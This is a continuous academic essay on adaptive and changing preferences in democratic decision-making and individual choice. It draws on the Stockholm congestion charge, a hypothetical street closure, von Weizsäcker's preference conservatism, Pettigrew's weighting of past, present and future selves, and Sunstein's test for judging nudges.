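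Stockholm accidentally ran a version of this test, because the charge had been off for several weeks when people voted. Support was still as high as it had been in the spring. This counts a little against the idea that people favoured whatever was in force, though a few weeks is a short time and everyone knew that the charge might return. Learning about the charge's effects doesn't explain the support well either, since beliefs about traffic hardly changed. People may have learned instead that they could live with the charge, and some interviews suggest this, but Eliasson doubts that relief could produce such a large and lasting rise in support in every group.

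### Influence and domination

Ingham accepts for the sake of argument everything Schumpeter says about voters, but argues that popular rule is still possible. He imagines an autocrat whose adviser can persuade him of anything about a policy's effect on unemployment. The autocrat still controls the policy, because it goes ahead only if he wants it to. If he didn't control it, the adviser would have no reason to deceive him. But the autocrat may lose control over unemployment, just as an investor with a dishonest adviser controls her portfolio but not when she can afford to retire.

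But if the adviser could make the autocrat want any policy at all, the adviser would be the real ruler. Ingham therefore adds a second condition for popular control, that no person or group controls what the people want. A group has such control only if it could make the people want any policy it chose, so having some influence over their preferences does not violate the condition.

Ingham doubts that politicians have such power. In one American experiment, Republicans became more favourable to expanding Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, after reading an invented report that their party supported it. But this kind of influence may work only because voters treat a party's position as information about whether a policy fits their values. A party that began endorsing policies regardless of those values would soon lose its influence. Rival parties also encourage their supporters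 to take different views, and Ingham conjectures that if all of them backed an unpopular policy, one would see an advantage in opposing it.

That last safeguard is weakest when the policy itself changes opinion. By 2012 no party in Stockholm opposed the charge, and opposing it would have won few votes. The town is a harder case if the mayor can close the street without a ballot. She can keep the town in favour of the open street by leaving it open, or bring it to favour closure by closing the street and waiting a year. On this one question she has exactly the control over the people's will that Ingham says defeats popular rule, though she never tries to persuade anyone and her rivals are free to campaign. A mayor bound by the ballot couldn't do this, because she would lose the first vote. Whether Ingham's condition holds may therefore depend on whether a government can act before it holds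 a vote.

### If politics always shapes opinion

The political theorist Lisa Disch argues that representatives always help to create the groups they speak for, a view she calls a mobilization conception of representation. She rejects the assumption that a public will exists before politics begins and that representatives then follow or corrupt it. For example, people who drive to work become a group with a view on congestion charges partly because parties and campaigners address them as motorists. If all representation works like this, politicians' influence on an opinion can't be enough to discredit it.

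Disch would therefore judge representation by its reflexivity rather than by how well it matches preferences that people already had. Reflexivity is roughly the extent to which a political system invites objections from the people it claims to represent and responds to them. Stockholm does fairly well by this measure, at least from the moment opponents got their referendum. But people who have adapted completely have no objections to raise. A quiet public may be content or may have stopped imagining anything else, and a measure based on objections doesn't easily distinguish the two. Which objections get raised also depends on who has the money and skill to mobilize them.

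Political scientists who measure responsiveness often treat the effect of policy on opinion as something to remove from their data. Scudder and Grillos, in a reply to an essay by Wlezien, argue that some of this effect is healthy. Citizens who discuss a decision on fair terms should learn new facts and come to accept other people's needs, so it would be odd to count their changed preferences against the process. Scudder and Grillos suggest also asking whether the people in charge gave citizens' views a fair hearing, which they call "uptake". They cite experimental evidence that Americans respond as favourably to being heard by officials as to getting the policies they want.

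This defence covers changes that come from discussion, but it is less clear that it covers those that come from habit. A driver who stops noticing the charge hasn't considered anyone's reasons or needs. The evidence about being heard can also count against the defence. If a hearing pleases people as much as a change of policy does, a government could listen, do as it liked and still find them satisfied. Scudder and Grillos accept that their approach doesn't specify an ideal level of agreement between policy and opinion, and they recommend comparing countries, periods and groups instead.

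### A measuring rod that changes length

These replies concern whether a majority's opinion deserves respect. They don't rank the town's two decisions, each of which has majority support once people have lived with it. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has tried to show when such a ranking is possible. His *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) compares the difficulty to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. Economists judge an economy by how well it satisfies preferences, but the economy helps to form those preferences. He believes this is why economists such as Stigler and Becker kept assuming that tastes are fixed. Such a rod might still be useful to someone who knew how its length depended on the table.

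He proposes as a law that people tend to value their present situation more than they would if they were used to a different one. He calls this "adaptive preferences" or "preference conservatism", and the second name avoids confusion with other uses of "adaptive". Let ρ(*x*) stand for the preferences a person settles into after living with *x*. Preferences are conservative if, whenever *y* is better than *x* according to ρ(*x*), *y* is also better than *x* according to ρ(*y*). For example, someone with conservative preferences who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after settling there. Fixed preferences always meet this condition.

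A person with conservative preferences can still prefer *A* when used to *A* and *B* when used to *B*. Von Weizsäcker asks whether the person could get from one to the other by smaller steps, each of which they would welcome at the time. He calls such a series an improving sequence.

Suppose a resident values each weekly hour of street closure at 1, but dislikes departures from what she is used to. When she is used to *a* hours, *h* hours are worth *h* − (*h* − *a*)²/20 to her. Starting from an open street, she rejects a jump to 60 hours, which would be worth 60 − 180 = −120. But she accepts 10 hours, worth 10 − 5 = 5. Once used to 10 she accepts 20, and so on up to 60. Once used to 60, she rejects a cut to 50, which would be worth 50 − 5 = 45 instead of 60. An improving sequence therefore leads from the open street to the closed one, but not back.

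In this example, each step raises the value of her situation, and getting used to the new situation raises it further. She therefore can't return to her starting point, because the value would have to be the same as when she began.

Von Weizsäcker proves a more general result without assuming that we can put numbers on satisfaction. His first theorem concerns a person choosing amounts of various goods, whose preferences depend on their own past consumption. If preferences are conservative, then no improving sequence is circular, provided that preferences vary without sudden jumps, more of every good is better, and the differences between one set of preferences and another stay within certain technical limits. The second theorem is a partial converse. If no improving sequence is circular, and a person with a given budget always settles on the same purchases in the long run, whatever they liked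 at first, then their preferences are conservative. There is then also a fixed ranking *V* such that *V*(*y*) > *V*(*x*) exactly when an improving sequence leads from *x* to *y*.

The ranking *V* is a constant standard of comparison because it doesn't depend on what a person is used to. To connect *V* with what people want, von Weizsäcker assumes that they would choose an improving sequence over staying where they are, even knowing that their preferences will change along the way. An economist can then call one situation better than another without imposing values on the people affected. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), von Weizsäcker adds that institutions can be stable and legitimate only if preferences are conservative, and he defends the general approach in his book *Freedom and adaptive preferences* (2025).

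### What the result leaves open

The further conditions matter a good deal for voting. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with only three options in which preferences are conservative but improvements still form a cycle.

| Used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | *B* | *A* | *C* |
| *B* | *C* | *B* | *A* |
| *C* | *A* | *C* | *B* |

This person gladly moves from *A* to *B*, from *B* to *C* and from *C* back to *A*. The theorem excludes such cases because a shopper can buy a little more or less of each good. A ballot usually offers a few separate options, so a ranking of them may not exist even if every voter's preferences are conservative.

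In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg objects to using improving sequences to judge what is better. People who drink or smoke come to value what they are used to, as the theory predicts, and each further cigarette may look like an improvement when they light it. It is far less plausible that they would choose the whole sequence in advance. Vanberg also worries about coercion. If *V* ranks 60 hours of closure above none, an economist might advise the council to impose all 60 at once on a resident who would have accepted them only gradually, as a parent might force a child to play the piano. Vanberg adds that someone who thinks people should make their own choices doesn't need a single correct ranking of the results.

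Von Weizsäcker does see a role for people who act before others are persuaded. He expects majorities with conservative preferences to vote for what they already have, so a society that decided everything by vote would stagnate. In a market, "preference entrepreneurs" can launch products that most people would have rejected at first but come to prefer. The Greens in Stockholm look like the political equivalent. But nobody has to buy a new product, while drivers who crossed the ring during charging hours had to pay unless their vehicle was exempt.

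He also accepts that people constantly shape one another's preferences. In *The Normative Co‐evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (2017) he argues that such influences are legitimate if they have to compete, which is close to Ingham's answer to Schumpeter. Critics reply that competition between influences doesn't guarantee that people can examine them. Someone facing many options may just take the one presented as standard, and more options may help them less than education and time to reflect.

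A medical experiment by Scott Halpern and colleagues shows how strong this tendency can be. Patients with terminal illnesses chose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. When comfort care was already ticked on the form, 77 per cent chose it, compared with 43 per cent when the other option was ticked. The researchers then told the patients that they had assigned the forms at random and let them change their answers. Only two of the 132 did. The experiment didn't test competing influences, but it suggests that telling people what has influenced them may not be enough to free them from it.

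In the town, the result can sometimes break the tie between the two decisions. If the fifteen would reject any closure while the street is open, and any reopening while it is closed, no improving sequence connects the two and the theory favours neither. But suppose the council proposes closing the street on Sundays, then at weekends and then all week, with a year to get used to each stage. If the fifteen support every step, each ballot goes 60 to 40 in favour. If no similar series of votes would reopen the street, closure has the stronger claim, because the fifteen would have reached it through decisions they agreed with at the time, without a mayor having to overrule them.

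Even then, the ranking is only that of the fifteen, and it gives the town no way to weigh their gain against the losses of the forty who opposed closure throughout and lost all three ballots. The result also depends on what the council puts to the vote. Von Weizsäcker accepts that where people end up may depend on where they started, and that they may stop at a point better than anything nearby but worse than something further away. If one series of popular steps leads to a closed street and another leads to an open street with wider pavements, the council's choice of which proposal to put first may also determine what the town eventually wants.

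## Should past, present or future preferences count?

Each of the town's fifteen swing voters faces a small version of the town's problem. She prefers the open street now but would prefer the closed one after living with it, so anyone who wants to respect her preferences has to choose between the two or combine them. Philosophers have mostly studied the problem in the case of a single person, where no one gains at someone else's expense.

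Suppose a resident is deciding whether to stay in her town or leave for a job in the city. She will get a little bored with the town if she stays, and will come to like city life if she leaves. The numbers below are utilities, which measure how strongly someone values an outcome and so carry more information than a ranking. Each later rating is the one she would give while living with that choice.

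| Option | Present rating | Later rating | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Leave | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

### Four rival answers

If only present preferences count, she should stay. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives a case where counting only present preferences goes wrong. Someone enjoys lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream at the end, and on Monday a friend offers to deliver one of them on Friday. It would be silly to order the sorbet just because it appeals on Monday.

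The case suggests counting only the preferences people hold when they live through the outcome. The resident should then leave, since 9 is more than 5. A follower of Stigler and Becker could add that her basic values never change. She always wants pleasure, say, or to have what she prefers at the time, and only the means of getting it change. Pettigrew accepts this for ice cream but not for everything people value. Imagine a writer who longs to have finished a novel the whole time she is writing it, but who will stop caring about it once it is published. She never has what she wants at the time, so the rule gives her no reason to write, yet writing hardly seems irrational. The rule also makes it too easy to abandon one's values, because under it people should make a choice whenever the person they became would be better satisfied, however much it would change them.

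People also have preferences about their preferences, and these might settle the question. Pettigrew describes a man who values seriousness and has little patience for jokes, but wishes he were a little more frivolous. That wish gives him a reason to spend time with a friend whose outlook will influence him. But such wishes can change along with the tastes they concern. If the resident would approve of loving the city only after moving there, she would need a third layer of preferences to decide between her present outlook and her later one, and that layer could change too. It is also not obvious that the higher layer should win. Someone who enjoys talent shows but wishes he preferred Handel could either change his taste or stop being ashamed of it. Strohmaier (2021), reviewing Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that readers may want more than the three pages the book gives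 this proposal.

Finally, there might be one correct set of values, which people's actual values only estimate. The resident could then treat her later enthusiasm as possible evidence of how good city life is. This would cover every case, but Pettigrew finds it implausibly strong because it requires exactly one way of rating every outcome to be right, not just that some values are mistaken.

### Pettigrew's average

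Pettigrew proposes that we treat a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group, on whose behalf the present self has to decide. She should take a weighted average of their utilities. The value of an option *a* is then

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*ₐ(*s*) Σᵢ *α*ₛᵢ *U*ₛᵢ(*a*).

Here *s* is a way things might turn out, including how her values develop, and *P*ₐ(*s*) is how likely she now thinks it is if she chooses *a*. *U*ₛᵢ(*a*) is the utility that her self at time *i* gives to that outcome, and *α*ₛᵢ is that self's weight. For each *s*, the weights add up to 1. She should choose the option with the highest value.

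The formula uses only the person's present beliefs. All her selves want their beliefs to be true, and her present beliefs should already take account of what she knows about her other selves. Those selves therefore have no complaint if she relies on her present beliefs, though they would if she relied only on her present values.

The resident knows how her values would develop, so her calculation is short. If we leave out her past and, for both options, give her present self weight *w* and her future self weight 1 − *w*, staying is worth 6*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + *w*, and leaving is worth 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*. Leaving is better if 9 − 5*w* > 5 + *w*, that is, if her present self has less than two thirds of the weight.

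Pettigrew averages the selves' utilities because combining their rankings would make Arrow's theorem apply again whenever there are three or more options. Selves can also rank options the same way for incompatible reasons, and he wants to combine those reasons, not the rankings they happen to produce.

But there are other ways to combine numbers, such as taking the median. Pettigrew argues for averages on the grounds that a compromise should be no further from anyone's view than it has to be. In his example, Omar rates the cinema at 3 and darts at 6, Pepijn rates them at 8 and 9, and Quentin at 6 and 3. A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be perverse, because 6 and 4 is closer to all three people's ratings. If we plot their ratings as points on a graph, the weighted averages fill the triangle between the points. For any compromise outside the triangle, some average is closer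 to all three corners, but no average can be improved on in this way. The result depends on using straight-line distance, which Pettigrew defends with five conditions that a measure of disagreement should meet.

The argument seems weaker for someone like the resident, whose choice determines which later self will exist. Each possible later self helps to value only the option that would produce it, staying or leaving, so no fixed group of selves supplies all the ratings. Even where the argument works, it doesn't determine the weights. The corners of the triangle are also averages, with all the weight on one self, so someone who thinks that only present preferences count can accept the whole argument and set *w* to 1.

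### How much weight for each self?

Pettigrew thinks that rationality imposes few limits on the weights given to past, present and future preferences. Equal weights can have the ugly consequence of favoring adaptation to oppression over resistance, even though they might look fair. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either resist, which would produce a society that she rates at 5 at every date, or learn to love things as they are. Her past and present selves rate the existing society at 2, but her future self would rate it at 12 if she learned to love it. With equal weights, resisting scores 5 and adapting scores (2 + 2 + 12)/3, or about 5.3.

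To avoid this, Pettigrew draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that how closely we are connected to a future self by memories, beliefs and values often matters more than the fact that it is the same person. In one example, a young Russian socialist arranges to give away the estates he will inherit, and makes his wife promise not to undo the arrangement even if he later asks her to. He does ask in middle age, and Parfit thinks she should refuse because, in the sense that matters, he is not the man to whom she made the promise.

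Pettigrew concludes that we may reasonably give less weight to selves whose values are far from ours. This can reverse the resident's decision. The self who stays would rate staying 1 point lower than she does now, but the self who leaves would rate leaving 5 points higher. If she gives the self who stays a weight of one half, the self who leaves a weight of one fifth, and her present self the rest in each case, staying is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 and leaving is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.

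A later self may therefore count for less the more strongly it disagrees. Pettigrew welcomes this in the case of Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. In the published version of the book, Fernando knows that after retiring he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gave his retired self a fixed weight, a strong enough love of portraits would outweigh the charity. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses the example with Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but knows she will later prefer to give. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits, although her later values seem morally better.

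Pettigrew could reply that better values deserve more weight, and his formula allows this. Burri sees that flexibility as a problem, because a formula that can fit almost any verdict once somebody adjusts the weights gives limited help to a person who doesn't know what to do. Burri still recommends the book and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

### Does a 9 mean the same to both selves?

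The resident's sums also assume that her present and later selves use the same scale. Utility scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit. Without a shared scale, the later self's 9 for leaving could equally be a 4 measured from a different zero, and staying would then win whatever the weights.

One way to align the scales is to give everyone's worst outcome a 0 and their best a 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise his utility for a lemon ice cream by imagining worse tortures, because this lowers the bottom of his scale. Another way is to find something that the person values equally before and after the change. Ice cream would not work for the resident, even if she says she will like it as much as ever. Once she has moved, any outcome in which she eats ice cream is also one in which she lives in the city, and her view of living there has changed.

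Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences. Suppose the resident now sees a gap of 5 points between two outcomes, such as staying in the town with a job and staying without one. If her later self could say that her liking for city life had grown by as much as that gap, leaving would rise from 4 to 9. A second such judgement, about another outcome, would fix both the zero and the unit. This is easier than judging the absolute strength of a desire. But only her later self can make the comparison, and the resident needs it before she decides. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people so much that they can't imagine their later outlook in advance. Moving to the city is probably less drastic, but the resident would still be guessing that leaving will rise to 9.

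### Do abandoned wishes have a claim?

The calculation left out the resident's past. Parfit wrote that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and that he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. Does that give him a reason to write poems after losing the desire? The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to base decisions partly on what they wanted ten years ago.

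Parfit and James Griffin offered a case against the view that past values count for nothing. A lifelong atheist who has always prized facing death without religion is suddenly terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. On this view he should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew agrees with them about the dying man but doubts that the case proves anything about past values, because the man may still hold his old values and be too frightened to act on them. To test this, Pettigrew imagines a woman who converts while looking at Michelangelo's *Pietà* and has a fatal accident on the way home. Few people would object if she called a priest, although she was an atheist just as recently as the man was.

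Pettigrew's own argument for counting past preferences rests on sacrifice. In his example, Blandine gave up evenings with friends throughout her youth to practise music and to study, so that she could support herself while playing in a band. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to study physics, for which her schoolwork has qualified her. Pettigrew compares her with a young woman whose grandmother worked long hours to educate the family and hoped her granddaughter would go to university. The granddaughter may surely give that hope some weight, and he argues that she ought to, because she justly benefited from the sacrifice. He thinks Blandine similarly owes something to her younger self for the evenings she gave up.

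But the grandmother died with her hopes intact, whereas Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's past selves also kept its values for as long as it existed. This will mainly persuade people who already think of a person as a series of selves. The argument is stronger for a town, whose earlier generations really were other people. The people who planted the limes on the main street knew they would not live to see the trees fully grown. If they planted them for later residents, the voters who now enjoy the shade may owe the planters' wishes some weight. That weight is probably small, since Pettigrew thinks the obligation is weaker when people could not refuse the benefit, and planting a row of trees is a modest sacrifice.

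### Choosing by the preferences a choice creates

The resident will love the city only if she moves there. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues that preferences of this kind are the right ones for judging how good a life is, although counting them may seem circular. He imagines a choice between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing folk fiddle in Sweden, where you would come to prefer whichever life you chose. He also imagines someone who would prefer being single if married, and being married if single.

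We might defer to the preferences you actually end up with. But then the philosopher's life is better only if you choose it, and you would have to know what you were going to do before you could work out what to do. We might instead call one life better than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you led. Bykvist shows that this can produce a cycle, using the same pattern as von Weizsäcker's three-option table. The person in that table prefers *B* to *A* whether used to *A* or to *B*, *C* to *B* whether used to *B* or to *C*, and *A* to *C* whether used to *C* or to *A*.

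Comparing your preferences between two lives can also miss how much you would like or dislike living them. Suppose you would rate both lives at −20 if you led the first, and both at +20 if you led the second. You would be indifferent between them in either case, but you would detest leading the first and love leading the second. Bykvist therefore compares how you would feel about each life while leading it, and ignores how you would feel about a life you never led. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) draws the same conclusion about which choice is prudent, and a reply, *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’* (2007), broadly accepts this solution.

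Pettigrew treats later selves in the same way. In one of his examples, a diner chooses between two pills, each followed by a dessert. The first makes her love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and she then eats the sorbet. The second makes her hate both, the chocolate slightly less, and she then eats the chocolate. After either pill she would rather have the chocolate, but she should obviously choose the first pill and the sorbet, because she would love what she ate. So knowing that you would be glad of a choice afterwards doesn't show that it was the right one.

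The two philosophers differ over the self who has to choose. To keep the problem simple, Bykvist assumes that people's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life, so no earlier self disagrees with a later one. But he accepts that people can want some things whether or not they will go on wanting them. Someone may want to be honest even in a future where she has become dishonest and no longer cares. Whether a preference depends on still being held seems a better guide to its weight than distance alone. If the resident prefers the town because she enjoys it, her preference loses most of its force in a future where she enjoys the city more. If she wants to stay out of loyalty to the place, her contentment after losing that loyalty doesn't address her reason for staying. The fifteen may differ in the same way. One might oppose closure because she hates detours, and another because she thinks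 it unfair to the shopkeepers. A year of pleasant walks addresses only the first objection.

### When the council has to compare people

A council can't simply let each resident set her own weights, because it has to compare one resident's gains with another's losses. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve asks whether a public authority could measure everyone's welfare by how far their preferences are satisfied, including their preferences about what sort of person to be. Paul, a struggling artist, rates his present life at 0.8 on a scale from 0 for the worst life he can imagine to 1 for the best. He rates life as a rich banker with a banker's values at 0.3, because he would hate to become such a person. If he did become one, he would rate that life at 1.

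If the authority judged each life by the preferences Paul has while leading it, it would count his conversion as a gain from 0.8 to 1. It would then value whatever helped to turn him into a banker above whatever helped him to remain an artist, which ignores his interest in shaping his own values. If it judged by his present preferences, it would keep treating Paul as badly off after he became a contented banker, by standards he no longer held. Voorhoeve thinks a compromise would have both faults. If the authority weighted Paul's preferences by how long he had held them, his thirty years as an artist would count for more than his ten as a banker. The authority would then conclude that evening classes in art appreciation were good for him, although he saw no value in them.

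This is a stronger objection to a council than to Pettigrew. The resident may give her past or future selves whatever weight she finds reasonable, but officials who choose the weights for her take a side in a dispute between her past, present and future selves. The 0-to-1 scale also has the weakness Pettigrew found, since a person with a lively imagination can move its endpoints.

Voorhoeve suggests that public bodies use a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, family life and success in one's main projects. The list should also include the conditions people need to keep or develop the values they want. The usual objection is that a single list can't respect each person's own view of her welfare. Voorhoeve replies that, once people's values can change, no measure of satisfied preferences fully respects it either. The list seems better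 suited to sharing out money or medical care than to deciding whether to close the street. Closure gives walkers more of some goods on the list and leaves drivers and shopkeepers with less of others, and the list doesn't determine how to weigh the gains against the losses.

### Three people, three dates

Groups face a further difficulty, which doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels. Suppose Mira, Tom and Ruth share a garden and must choose between two designs, A and B. Their choice will stay in place for three seasons and won't affect what they want.

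| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Prefers most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | A | A | B | A |
| Tom | A | B | A | A |
| Ruth | B | B | B | B |
| Majority that season | A | B | B | |

If we first ask which design each person prefers most often, the answers are A, A and B, so most people favour A. If we instead ask which design the majority prefers each season, the answers are A, B and B, so B wins in most seasons. The results differ even though everyone has reported their preferences correctly and both methods use only majority rule.

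The conflict arises because majority rule discards the size of each majority before the next stage. Ruth prefers B in all three seasons, but her 3–0 counts no more than Mira's 2–1 for A. A similar puzzle in political science is Ostrogorski's paradox, in which most voters agree with one party on most issues, but a different party has majority support on most issues.

Combining each person's answers first makes sense if what matters is how things go for each member, since A suits two of the three most of the time. If congruence is what matters, it makes sense to combine each season's answers first, since B matches the current majority more often. Majority rule can't settle which of these the group should care about. Pooling all nine answers gives B by 5 to 4, but this adds the assumption that every answer is equally important.

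Adding up utilities removes the conflict, because the total is the same whether we add by person or by season first. Suppose Mira and Tom prefer A by 3 points whenever they prefer it, and every preference for B is by 1 point. If points for A are positive and points for B are negative, the totals for Mira, Tom and Ruth are 5, 5 and −3, and the totals for spring, summer and autumn are 5, 1 and 1. Both sets add up to 7, so A wins. If every preference were by 1 point, the total would be −1 either way and B would win.

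This method requires somebody to put nine sets of feelings, three for each person, on one scale so that they can be compared between people and over time. Ballots don't record this information, and members who knew how the group would use it would have a reason to exaggerate. A minority with strong feelings can also outweigh the majority. If Ruth preferred B by 10 points each season, B would win even if Mira and Tom each preferred A by 3 points all year.

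The town could use the same method to weigh the fifteen against the forty who oppose closure throughout, which von Weizsäcker's ranking could not do. Suppose each of the fifteen rates the open street as the resident rated staying, and the closed street as she rated leaving. With equal weights, closure is better for each of them by 1 point. If it is better by 2 points for each of the 45 constant supporters and worse by 3 for each of the forty opponents, the total is 90 + 15 − 120 = −15, and the street should stay open. If closure is worse by only 2 points for each opponent, the total is +25 and the street should close. That second result depends on the fifteen's changed preference. If they had gone on preferring the open street by 2 points each, the total would be 90 − 30 − 80 = −20, and the street should stay open.

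When a group's membership changes, adding up preferences may not be enough to choose between options, even if anyone can check the sums. Suppose a group has two members, Ada and Joe, and Joe leaves after the first year. In that year Ada is indifferent between A and B, and Joe prefers B by 4 points. In the second year Ada prefers A by 4. If preferences for A count as positive, the total is zero, which favours neither option. Averaging over each person's time in the group gives Ada 2 and Joe −4, which favours B. Averaging over the members present each year gives −2 for the first year and 4 for the second, which favours A. Even if a town whose residents come and go knows exactly how everyone feels, it still has to decide whether it owes equal weight to each resident, to each year or to each year of residence.

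## Which changes of mind should a decision respond to?

The sums for the garden and the town included every reported preference as if it deserved to count. But a voter may mark the ballot differently from last year because they have learned something, are tired or have believed a false rumour, and nobody counting the ballots can tell the reason. A council that wants to respond to what people have learned, and not to inattention or deception, needs a way to tell these changes apart.

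### The same patients, over and over

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's answers to a moral question change within about two weeks. Online participants saw pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and chose which of the two should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and any violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, about two days apart. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants would not remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions.

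On average, these 404 people changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers least often when nearly all the facts favoured one patient.

The researchers measured "response stability" as the share of a participant's answers to a repeated pair that match her most common answer. Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses patient A eight times scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but a person who tossed a coin each time would average about 0.62, because one side usually comes up more often. The measure ignores the order of the answers. A participant who chooses A four times and then B six times seems to have changed her mind, while one who gives the same ten answers in a mixed order seems to be wavering, but both score 0.6.

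A second measure, "model stability", concerns how people decide. For each participant and session, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts her choices from the facts about the patients. They then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed about 10,000 random pairs, and corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

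If two models agree on 85 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

Dividing the participants at the median of each measure gives four groups.

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people, who used few facts and came to rely on them more | 49 people, who began with more facts and also narrowed them down |
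| Unstable answers | 55 people, who went on weighing many facts in much the same way | 153 people, who weighed many facts and kept changing their importance |

The table shows what people did but not why. Those who narrowed down the facts may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired after dozens of pairs and looked for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

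The researchers argue that the instability is more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. That evidence seems weak, since a brief lapse of attention can change a close decision but not an easy one. Better evidence comes from models they trained to predict each person's choices. For the 153 people in the least stable group, predictions usually got worse as more time passed after the training session. Random wavering alone would make predictions equally poor at every date, so some of these people's standards probably did drift, although growing carelessness could also explain the decline.

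The participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions, and real values may change more over years than over days. Still, the study could not separate second thoughts from fatigue even with up to ten answers from each person to the same question, and the town has only two ballots, a year apart.

### Asking people whether they approve

One remedy is to ask the people who changed. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed this kind of test for nudges, asking whether a nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Nudges are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options, such as enrolling staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out.

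The test of whether people are better off by their own judgement works well when they wanted the result all along. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) imagines a smoker who has long wished to quit and does so after the government puts disturbing pictures on cigarette packets. He approves of the pictures both before and after they work. But sometimes the two judgements differ, as with another man Sunstein imagines, who enjoys talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. He then can't imagine why anyone would do it. If only approval beforehand counted, his old habit would be a reason against the warnings, and nobody could justify a change by what people learned from it.

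Judging a decision only by whether people approve of it afterwards is too lenient a test. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it to the alternatives. If she had started with an expensive plan, she would have preferred that one. Sunstein accepts that the test can't settle which of the two plans to choose and only rules out a plan that Mary would dislike once she had it. To go further, he suggests studying people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people choose when nobody steers them.

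Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test is also indeterminate for life-changing experiences, because people may be happy with either choice. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, examines an earlier version of this objection through the case of a man who would rather stay childless. The government nudges him into adopting, he comes to love the child, and he is then glad of the nudge, but only because it changed his values. Similarly, a mayor who closes the street and waits a year for people to approve could win their approval only because the closure changed their preferences.

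Being glad of a choice afterwards does not justify it, even if the gladness is sincere and lasting. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in which Deborah has a virus and wants a baby. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but the risk will be gone if she waits three months. Deborah should obviously wait, even though if she didn't, she would love the child she had and would not wish for a different one.

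### Asking twice, and Pettigrew's replacement

The natural fix is to require approval both before and after the change. This protects the man who would rather stay childless, but Pettigrew shows that it fails for another man, who is drawn to parenthood but will be unhappy as a parent. The numbers are the utilities he gives to each life.

| When he is asked | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
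| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After deciding not to adopt | 120 | 128 |

Like the diner with the two pills, he ranks the options the same way whatever happens, but he will rate his life at 12 if he adopts and at 120 if he doesn't. A nudge towards adoption would pass both checks and leave him much worse off.

Pettigrew therefore still tests a nudge on both occasions, but now it must be better each time according to the weighted average of the person's past, present and future utilities. He thinks people should make such decisions this way anyway. If the man gives three quarters of the weight to his present self and the rest to his future self, adopting is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. Staying childless is worth 120, so the nudge fails the test.

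The man who prefers to stay childless rates a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but after adopting he would rate parenthood at 128. With the same weights, adopting is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless. The nudge therefore passes, which is surprising because this was the case that made approval afterwards look suspect. It would fail only if he gave his present self more than about 97 per cent of the weight. So a change can still largely justify itself if it makes people enthusiastic enough.

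To prevent abuse, Pettigrew requires that the weights be the man's own. A government may not nudge him until it has found out how much he cares about the person he would become. If he has never thought about it, the government needs strong evidence of what he would decide if he did. Pettigrew thinks a government that went further would be shaping its citizens' ends, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He admits that the necessary knowledge is hard to get.

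The town's council would find it even harder, because it would need to know the weights of all fifteen swing voters, and few people could say what weight they give. Closure also isn't a nudge, because drivers can't opt out of it. A test for gentle steering seems too weak for a policy that people have to obey.

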